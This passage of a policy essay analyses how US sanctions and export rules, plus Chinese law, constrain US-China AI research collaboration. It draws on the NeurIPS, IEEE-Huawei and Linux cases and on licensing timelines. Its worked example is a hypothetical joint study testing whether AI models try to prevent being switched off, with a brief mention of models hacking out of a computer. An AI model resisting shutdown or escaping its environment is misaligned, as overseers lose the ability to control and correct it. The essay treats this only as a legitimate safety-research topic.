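The word "affiliated" also covers more people than OFAC's rules, which do not block a person merely for working at a blocked company. A professor who advises such a company one day a week could count as affiliated with it even if she wrote her paper entirely at her university. OFAC would have little reason to object to NeurIPS reviewing that paper.

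In another respect the rule is too lenient, because the "Non-SDN" label also covers the blocked MiraclePlus venture funds. This will probably never matter to NeurIPS, since venture funds rarely write machine-learning papers.

NeurIPS has a stronger case for treating peer review as a service, because reviewers are supposed to suggest improvements, and OFAC does not accept such suggestions as exempt information. OFAC's 2004 licences for journals cover only certain embargoed countries, but the NeurIPS foundation could have asked for its own licence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the foundation should at least have said whether it had tried.

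Roudi and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, liked the idea of moving conferences out of the United States. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for chip designs, moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 after foreign members worried about American trade restrictions. If NeurIPS did the same, it would no longer be a US person. But its American reviewers and organizers still would be, so they could not knowingly review a blocked company's paper, and the conference could hardly run without them.

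### What happened after the apology

CAST did not change its position after the apology, according to The Wire China. A former NeurIPS area chair (a senior organizer of reviews) in China said that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit because it might seem "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Nobody in Beijing had forbidden them to submit, but they acted with much the same caution that produced the handbook.

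He also said that national scientific bodies, including CAST, had asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how they could compete better. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organizing committee, wrote online, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

There are no published figures for Chinese participation in the December 2026 conference. *AI顶会正在悄然改变* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报, reports that researchers are presenting nearly 8,000 papers and that attendance may pass the previous year's record of 26,400. These totals don't point to a collapse, but the conference is growing so fast that a fairly large boycott might not show up in them.

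Some prominent Chinese researchers did take part. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to give one of the main invited talks in Sydney. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first person to give such a talk while working at a university or research institute in mainland China. The organizing committee also includes a tutorial chair from Peking University.

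Chinese researchers kept submitting to IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, after the CCF downgraded it from its A category to B. They sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60 percent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The article concludes that people may overestimate the CCF's influence on where researchers submit. This is weak evidence about NeurIPS, because publishing at a B-rated conference only earns researchers less credit, while publishing at NeurIPS in 2026 could look disloyal.

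### Huawei's reviewers and Russia's Linux maintainers

The engineering society IEEE made a similar mistake seven years earlier. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers or handle them as editors, though they could still submit their own. IEEE apparently feared that showing Huawei's staff an unpublished manuscript would count as exporting technology to the company. But the export rules already let authors who intended to publish share such manuscripts with reviewers.

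Chinese scientists resigned from IEEE's editorial boards, and the CCF suspended its ties with IEEE's communications society. IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, less than a week after it became public, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

The Linux case ended differently. Linux is the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers, who are volunteers and company engineers, approve changes to its core, the kernel. In October 2024 a senior developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, removed about a dozen maintainers from the official list, most of them with Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said the removed maintainers could return if they supplied enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision.

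Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, explained a few days later that the restriction applied to people whose employers were on the SDN List, subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or owned or controlled by a listed company. In January 2025 the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that supports the project, published guidance warning that sanctions can apply even where export controls do not, because making code public does not make it legal to provide a service to a blocked party. It said developers could generally look at an unsolicited patch from such a party, but that working with the patch's author to improve it was riskier.

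The guidance is sensible and follows OFAC's rules quite closely, but the maintainers got it three months too late. Kroah-Hartman's approach also made some individuals prove that they did not work for a blocked company.

The three institutions faced different legal risks, since some of the Russians worked for companies under blocking sanctions, while Huawei was not under such sanctions. They also faced different consequences for excluding people. Chinese researchers write a large share of the papers IEEE and NeurIPS publish, so a boycott would have hurt both. The Russian maintainers were few and had no comparable way to retaliate. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese boycotts would probably be less effective, because American institutions would face more pressure at home to cut ties.

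### The compliance officer's case

A compliance officer at a small non-profit could reasonably defend this caution. She can't predict whether OFAC would treat a mistake leniently. Her bank might close the organization's account over a sanctions inquiry, even one that ended without a fine. And once a lawyer has warned the board about a risk, continuing the work could look like a wilful violation, which is a crime.

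Asking the government first is often too slow. The foundation that wanted to invite sanctioned politicians to Beirut got permission about two years after OFAC refused, and only after suing. NeurIPS published its handbook in March, and its submission deadline was in May. If it had asked OFAC about a doubtful case that spring, the reviewers would probably have finished before OFAC answered.

The officer also risks more by approving contact than by refusing it, because her employer will blame her if it has to pay a fine but will hardly notice if a good paper from Shenzhen goes to another conference.

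This defence works well for hard questions, such as whether a reviewer's comments count as a service. It is much weaker for NeurIPS's first rule, because anyone who looked up Huawei in OFAC's tool would have seen "Non-SDN" beside its name. NeurIPS also had 26,400 attendees in 2025 and could consult lawyers. A small workshop run by three professors has a better excuse, but it could still limit the damage by refusing only clear SDN matches, telling authors why, and letting them correct a mistaken match.

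### Whether joint research has declined

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years from the Web of Science, a large database of scholarly work. She found that the share co-written by Chinese and American researchers has fallen in recent years, and that their collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. She told The Wire China that collaboration is splitting into two networks, one centred on each country. Her figures may be incomplete, because AI researchers publish most of their important work at conferences, which the Web of Science covers less well than journals.

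The share of joint papers can fall even as their number rises. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of US-Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, although it grew by only 2.1 percent in the final year. China's total output has grown enormously. If 10 percent of Chinese papers had an American co-author, and China then doubled its output while joint papers grew by a tenth, the share would fall to 5.5 percent. Part of the decline therefore probably reflects growth in China's output rather than ended collaborations.

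Surveys show widespread fear among researchers, especially after the China Initiative. This Justice Department campaign against economic espionage ran from November 2018 to February 2022. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Many of the academics charged were accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American grant agencies, and had not broken sanctions or export rules.

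*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 65 percent worried about collaborating with China. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. The survey also covered many fields besides AI.

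Two publication studies suggest that the fear changed what scientists did. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators in other countries. The first group became less productive after the National Institutes of Health began investigating ties to China in 2018. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans published lower-quality work after the China Initiative began. Both studies have comparison groups, which makes them better evidence of cause and effect than a count of joint papers. But neither isolates AI, and both measure the effect of investigations rather than sanctions or export controls.

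AI researchers describe similar caution. Ren Mengye of New York University, the 2025 communications chair for NeurIPS, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. An unnamed computer scientist at a leading American public university said he fears unwanted attention and so is careful with Chinese colleagues, even though all his research is public.

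### Law, visas, funding and rivalry

The law's direct effect on joint AI papers has probably been small. American rules still allow, as they did in 2019, a professor to write an open paper with almost any colleague at an unblocked Chinese university. The chip controls began in 2022, three years after the peak Zhang found. American publishers have also kept accepting Chinese work. Counted by corresponding author, 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the New York-based Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025 came from China, twice the 2020 figure.

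Visas may well matter more. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions it linked to the Chinese military, and it revoked more than 1,000 visas within months. The pandemic closed borders at about the same time, so researchers could not meet potential collaborators.

Visa decisions by countries other than the United States can also keep Chinese researchers from attending conferences. At IJCAI 2026 in Bremen, Chinese researchers made up 26 percent of registrations (669 people), but a reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer in the hall. An Bo, one of the conference's organizers, blamed visa refusals by strict German officers in Guangzhou.

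Fewer Chinese researchers now move to the United States. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. An earlier study by Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was still good at keeping the Chinese researchers it already had. Many joint papers begin with friendships between former students and supervisors, so the drop in moves will probably reduce collaboration for years, whatever happens to sanctions.

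Some of the movement is surely a response to American policy, but China also has better laboratories and better-paid AI jobs than it did ten years ago. Funding decisions in both countries can also limit contact. In March, CAST withdrew travel money that American law had never restricted.

Commercial rivalry limits contact with the most advanced laboratories. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote 0.3 percent of the papers at NeurIPS 2026, according to 中国科学报. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told *Nature*, the newspaper's source, that such companies no longer publish their most important results. A Chinese academic who wanted to work with them would face that secrecy before any sanctions check.

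## Licences and exemptions, worked through for one joint project

An American laboratory that wanted to keep working with a Chinese university during a conflict would usually need a licence. The government could issue one under any applicable law, including the Trading with the Enemy Act. But licences often take months to get, and in 2026 OFAC withdrew its main academic licences for Iran within two weeks.

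### Permission under TWEA

The President can permit anything that section 3 of TWEA forbids. Section 5(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, lets him grant licences "special or general, temporary or otherwise" to any person or class of persons. He could license one professor to email one colleague, or every American university to write to every Chinese one. He can also delegate this power to an official, as Franklin Roosevelt did in February 1942 when he gave the Treasury his power to license trade.

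Section 3(c) treats messages separately and requires the sender to submit each one for approval. The same clause lets the President exempt whole categories by regulation, such as comments on scientific papers.

The act's exemption for people in government service would help much less, because it does not cover messages to an enemy. A professor at the University of Michigan probably could not use it at all, because she works for a state university, not the "United States Government". A federal research grant might not change that.

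### How quickly OFAC can withdraw a licence

OFAC's Iran rules used to offer scholars several general licences. *General License G* (2014) let American universities sign student exchange agreements with Iranian ones and give Iranian students scholarships. Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* describes another licence that let Iranians take part in public conferences in the United States. During the pandemic OFAC added a temporary licence for online teaching. That licence excluded software on the Commerce Control List, according to *OFAC Eases Rules to Allow for More Remote Learning in Iran*.

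An AI project would have fitted these licences badly. For some courses, General License G covered science and engineering only at an introductory level, and only as part of degrees in fields such as law or business, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. American students could do noncommercial research at Iranian universities, but at graduate level only in certain fields, such as the humanities (Duane Morris, *OFAC Issues General License G*).

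On August 24, 2026, OFAC indefinitely suspended General License G, the conference licence and three others, effective the same day. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) gives reasons including Iran's attacks on American partners, its weapons programmes and its disruption of energy markets, none of which were related to the scholars' work. A separate licence gave people until September 8 to wind down existing arrangements.

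Two weeks is far too short to replace a suspended academic general licence with a specific one. The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) told staff that a specific licence takes 3 to 12 months or longer, and that any activity needing one must stop until it arrives. Then on September 10, two days after the wind-down ended, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) announced a presumption of denial for specific licence applications involving Iran, with exceptions for cases such as a risk to life.

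The general licence for publishing with Iran seems to still be in force. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), updated on September 8, does not list it among the suspended licences. The update did suspend OFAC's policy on licensing work for aircraft safety, so a safety purpose does not guarantee protection from suspension.

OFAC's refusal rate for licences is hard to work out. It publishes figures on applications to sell food, medicine and medical devices to Iran, which American law restricts less than most exports. From January to March 2026 it received 322 of these applications and made 298 decisions, according to OFAC's *Report of Licensing Activities* (2026). It issued three licences and denied none. Nearly all the other decisions were probably "close-outs", which could mean that an applicant gave up or never needed a licence.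 Between July and September 2025, OFAC issued 10 licences, returned 10 applications without action and again denied none. Because so few applicants get a licence, a researcher can learn little from the absence of refusals.

Some applicants wait far longer than a year. In *OFAC Case No. SDGT-1471-1*, OFAC held an application for about two and a half years, then returned it because the State Department had not provided foreign-policy guidance. OFAC often needs such guidance, and the State Department would have other priorities in a war with China.

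### Official business of the US government and the United Nations

Many sanctions programmes exempt official business. In the US sanctions rules on Russia, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exempt transactions* exempts from the main blocking provisions any transaction for the official business of the US government or the United Nations, including UN agencies. The exemption covers employees, contractors and grantees. This could matter a great deal to a university, because a laboratory with a federal research grant is a grantee.

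The transaction must also be "for the conduct of the official business" of the government or the UN, so having a grant is not enough. A laboratory would have a good argument if the National Science Foundation paid it to compare tests with a Chinese university and the award described that work, but a much weaker one if the grant only paid for the laboratory's computers. A contract with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also works on AI standards, might qualify too.

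The exemption also varies between programmes. The Ukraine-related sanctions rules exempt only US government business, and only from some of their bans. OFAC covers the rest with a general licence. *Exempt transactions* explains that OFAC usually calls something exempt only if a statute or the President's order puts it beyond OFAC's reach. OFAC could therefore withdraw the general licence alone, while removing an exemption might require a new order from the President. *Exempt transactions* adds that IEEPA's own exemptions apply even where OFAC's rules do not mention them, so OFAC could not ban the export of published papers to China by leaving the information exemption out of its regulations.

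None of this would help much in a declared war, because a sanctions regulation cannot lift the bans that Congress wrote into TWEA.

### Commerce Department licences

Commerce handles licence applications faster than OFAC, at least on paper. It must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 38 days in 2023.

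Exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey of only 31 respondents, 56 percent reported average waits of more than 180 days. Some companies had applications pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because BIS's average covers all countries and excludes pending applications. Companies with bad experiences may also have been more willing to answer a survey about delays.

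Licence applications for China take longer and fail more often than most. In the 2022 budget year, the government approved 69.9 percent of them and took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 days for all countries, according to the South China Morning Post (2023). From the 2018 through 2022 budget years, BIS decided 24,048 applications for China and approved 17,801, or 74 percent (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2024).

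Past approval rates are no longer a useful guide for Chinese companies on the Entity List. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving them (67 percent). Export Compliance Daily (2024) notes that the rate was so high partly because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies of any nationality, and only for unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country, so a joint research project would have almost no chance of getting one.

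### Permissions on the Chinese side

A Chinese professor would need permission too. His university would have to approve an official trip. The commerce authorities would have to license the export of any technology on China's restricted list, and a large transfer of personal data might need a security assessment. For an ordinary exchange of test results, the most useful document would probably be a written clearance from his university, since the espionage law punishes people who provide material "illegally". The clearance would not bind the state security ministry, however.

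Decree 835 lets Chinese organisations apply to the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with a foreign measure. An American licence might require the Chinese university to certify that no military unit would see the results, or to keep records for OFAC. If Beijing had forbidden compliance with the sanctions, the university might need the ministry's permission before it could accept those terms.

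### Six acts at three stages

Suppose a laboratory at an American university and a Chinese state university are testing whether AI models resist being shut down. They give a model a task, tell it that someone is about to switch it off, and record whether it tries to prevent this. They plan to publish the results, but the American laboratory keeps the test code private.

At the first stage, which is today, the Chinese university is not on any American list. At the second stage, American and Chinese forces are fighting without a declaration of war, and the President has used IEEPA to block the whole Government of China, defined broadly enough to include state universities. At the third stage, Congress has declared war and the block remains in force. Nobody has a licence. A question mark means that a court could reasonably decide the other way.

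| Act | Today | Government-wide block | Declared war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a published paper | Legal (published work is outside the EAR) | Legal (information exemption) | Illegal? (TWEA's ban on messages) |
| Unpaid video call | Legal (nothing controlled) | Depends on what they discuss? (ban on services) | Illegal (TWEA's ban on messages) |
| Tailored comments on a draft | Legal (fundamental research exclusion) | Illegal? (OFAC's "fully created" rule) | Illegal (TWEA's ban on messages) |
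| Sharing private test code | Legal (EAR99, unlisted recipient) | Illegal? (ban on giving goods and services) | Illegal (TWEA's bans on trade and messages) |
| $40,000 travel grant | Legal (no rule against it) | Illegal (ban on giving funds) | Illegal (TWEA's ban on trade) |
| $300,000 of cloud credits | Legal (below the chip-rental threshold) | Illegal (ban on services) | Illegal (TWEA's ban on trade, and the block) |

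Everything in the project is legal today, though for the code and the credits that depends on details. If the test also checked whether a model could hack its way out of a computer, the code might contain controlled attack software and need a licence. The $300,000 in credits pays for 100,000 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip at an assumed price of $3 an hour, or about 11 chips running for a year. That is far below the roughly 760 chips at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply.

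The doubtful cases are nearly all in the middle column. On a video call, the two professors could safely talk about a paper they had both read, or about how their families were coping with the war. The American would have a much weaker legal position if she spent the hour fixing a fault in her partner's experiment. Comments on a draft are riskier still, because they are almost exactly what OFAC's rule against improving unfinished work covers. She could argue that the rule contradicts the statute, and she could cite the ruling in which Furman stopped the government from punishing two law professors for advising a sanctioned prosecutor. But that ruling protects only those law professors and did not involve a war.

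The private code is a harder case still. It already exists, so it is not unfinished work, and she has not adapted it for her partner. But the courts that accepted OFAC's reading contrasted custom products with material that circulates widely in a standard form, and only about ten people have this code. She would probably lose in court, at least if she also helped her partner install it. She could legally send him the code if she published it first, but then every AI developer could train on it.

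The travel grant is plainly illegal at the second stage if she pays it to the university. If she instead bought plane tickets for named researchers herself, IEEPA's travel exemption might protect her. It would be worth asking a lawyer about this, though the visitors would also have to apply for visas during a war.

In a declared war, publishing the paper is the only one of the six acts that could plausibly be legal. Its legality depends on whether the information exemption in section 5 of TWEA also limits the ban on messages in section 3, and read literally, the exemption does not.

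### The penalties for the two payments

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the maximum civil penalty for violating IEEPA is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore $377,700 for the $40,000 travel grant and $600,000 for the $300,000 of cloud credits. The fixed amount has not changed since January 2025, and the next adjustment would normally come in January 2027.

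These figures assume one violation each. If the laboratory gave out the credits in 12 monthly portions of $25,000, and OFAC counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be 12 times $377,700, or about $4.5 million. For an honest mistake that the university itself reported, OFAC would probably start its penalty calculation at $20,000 for the grant and $150,000 for the credits.

A declared war would not raise these maximums. TWEA's civil penalty is a flat $111,308 (OFAC, 2025), so the government would do better to keep using IEEPA against a large payment. More importantly, a declared war could make an ordinary email to Beijing a crime.

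Unpaid or badly paid advice can also lead to a large settlement. In September 2026 an individual agreed to pay OFAC $1,427,230 over management consulting for an Iranian software company, Iranian dividends and a property purchase. OFAC considered the case egregious, and the person had not reported it. A professor's comments on a draft are very different from this conduct, but both the comments and the consulting count as services under OFAC's rules.

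### What the Chinese partner risks

American sanctions do not directly bind the Chinese professor while he is in China. But IEEPA also punishes anyone who causes a violation. If he hid his employer's name to get the cloud credits, American prosecutors could charge him, and he might be arrested on a later trip abroad. His main worries would be at home, and they exist already in peacetime:

| Act | Risk to him today | Reason |
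|---|---|---|
| Receiving a published paper | Almost none | He discloses nothing |
| Unpaid video call | Low to moderate | He may be asked about unpublished tests of a Chinese company's model |
| Getting comments on a draft | Fairly low | He must first send unpublished work abroad |
| Receiving private test code | Low | The risk begins if he sends back results or his own improved code |
| Accepting the travel grant | Moderate | He needs approval for the trip, and foreign money attracts suspicion |
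| Using the cloud credits | Moderate | Data, and perhaps a company's model, would go to American servers |

The project's subject gives him some protection. A test of whether a model resists shutdown has no obvious link to state secrets, and his government says it supports work on AI safety. He would lose much of that protection if the model came from a company with army contracts, or if a ministry had commissioned the test.

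Fighting would make every act on the list more dangerous. Officials could easily decide that unpublished results about a Chinese model were "intelligence" under article 111 of the Criminal Law, and a $40,000 grant would then look like payment for them. If the government mobilized his laboratory for defence work, he might not be free to discuss even his old experiments. The crime of aiding the enemy fits badly, because in most of these acts he receives something rather than providing it.

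He also cannot know the American side's legal position. An American who stops answering his emails may be obeying TWEA, waiting for a response from OFAC, or afraid. If he keeps writing to ask why, he adds to a record of wartime contact with an enemy country, and his own security services can read that record.

### What the two laboratories could arrange now

The laboratories could take some precautions without a licence. They could check the test code for anything controlled and exchange it while that is still legal. They could also agree on one procedure for running the test, with separate budgets and computers so that neither side would have to pay the other. If contact then became illegal, each could run the same test separately and publish the results. The American professor could still read her partner's papers online during an undeclared war, and probably during a declared one. In a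 declared war, however, TWEA would forbid anyone to bring her a printed copy from abroad except through the regular mail. The laboratories could no longer ask each other why their results differed, which is often the most useful part of a joint project.

The US government could also draft a general licence for AI safety exchanges before a crisis and keep it ready to issue. The licence would specify which American institutions could use it and which Chinese ones they could deal with. It could permit calls, joint papers and comments on drafts for research that both sides meant to publish. It would need to treat academic institutions as separate from the government, as the publishing licence for Iran does, or it would leave out most of the Chinese universities that matter.

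OFAC can license what IEEPA forbids, but the draft should also invoke the President's powers under sections 3(c) and 5(a) of TWEA. It should name that act expressly, because in 1942 the Treasury cancelled the effect of nearly all existing licences that did not refer to its new wartime ruling. BIS would also have to agree to a matching permission for private code, in case it added the Chinese university to the Entity List.

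The government could revoke even a signed licence overnight, as it did with the Iranian ones. It could promise a longer wind-down period, perhaps 90 days, but it could break that promise. Congress could give better protection by writing the exemption into one of the Taiwan sanctions bills, so that OFAC could not withdraw it. However, few senators are likely to want to be seen helping Chinese laboratories, especially in a bill meant to punish China.

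There is a serious argument for refusing the licence. A test that shows when a model resists shutdown also shows its developer what to fix, and armies want dependable models too. People could describe ordinary engineering help as safety work. Prosecutors would struggle to punish a transfer that the licence covered, even if it turned out to have helped the Chinese military. The officials checking the exchanges would need to understand AI well enough to notice such problems, and the armed forces would want the same experts.

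This objection has little force against comments on a paper that both sides will publish, because the Chinese army can read the finished paper anyway. During a war, the United States would also have its own reasons to find out whether Chinese models can be switched off. The objection is much stronger against sharing private test code, which is valuable partly because few people have it. It is strongest against providing cloud credits, since nobody can be sure what a rented computer is training. A sensible draft would therefore permit conversation and joint writing, send each request to share code to an official who had to answer within a fixed time, and exclude money and computing.
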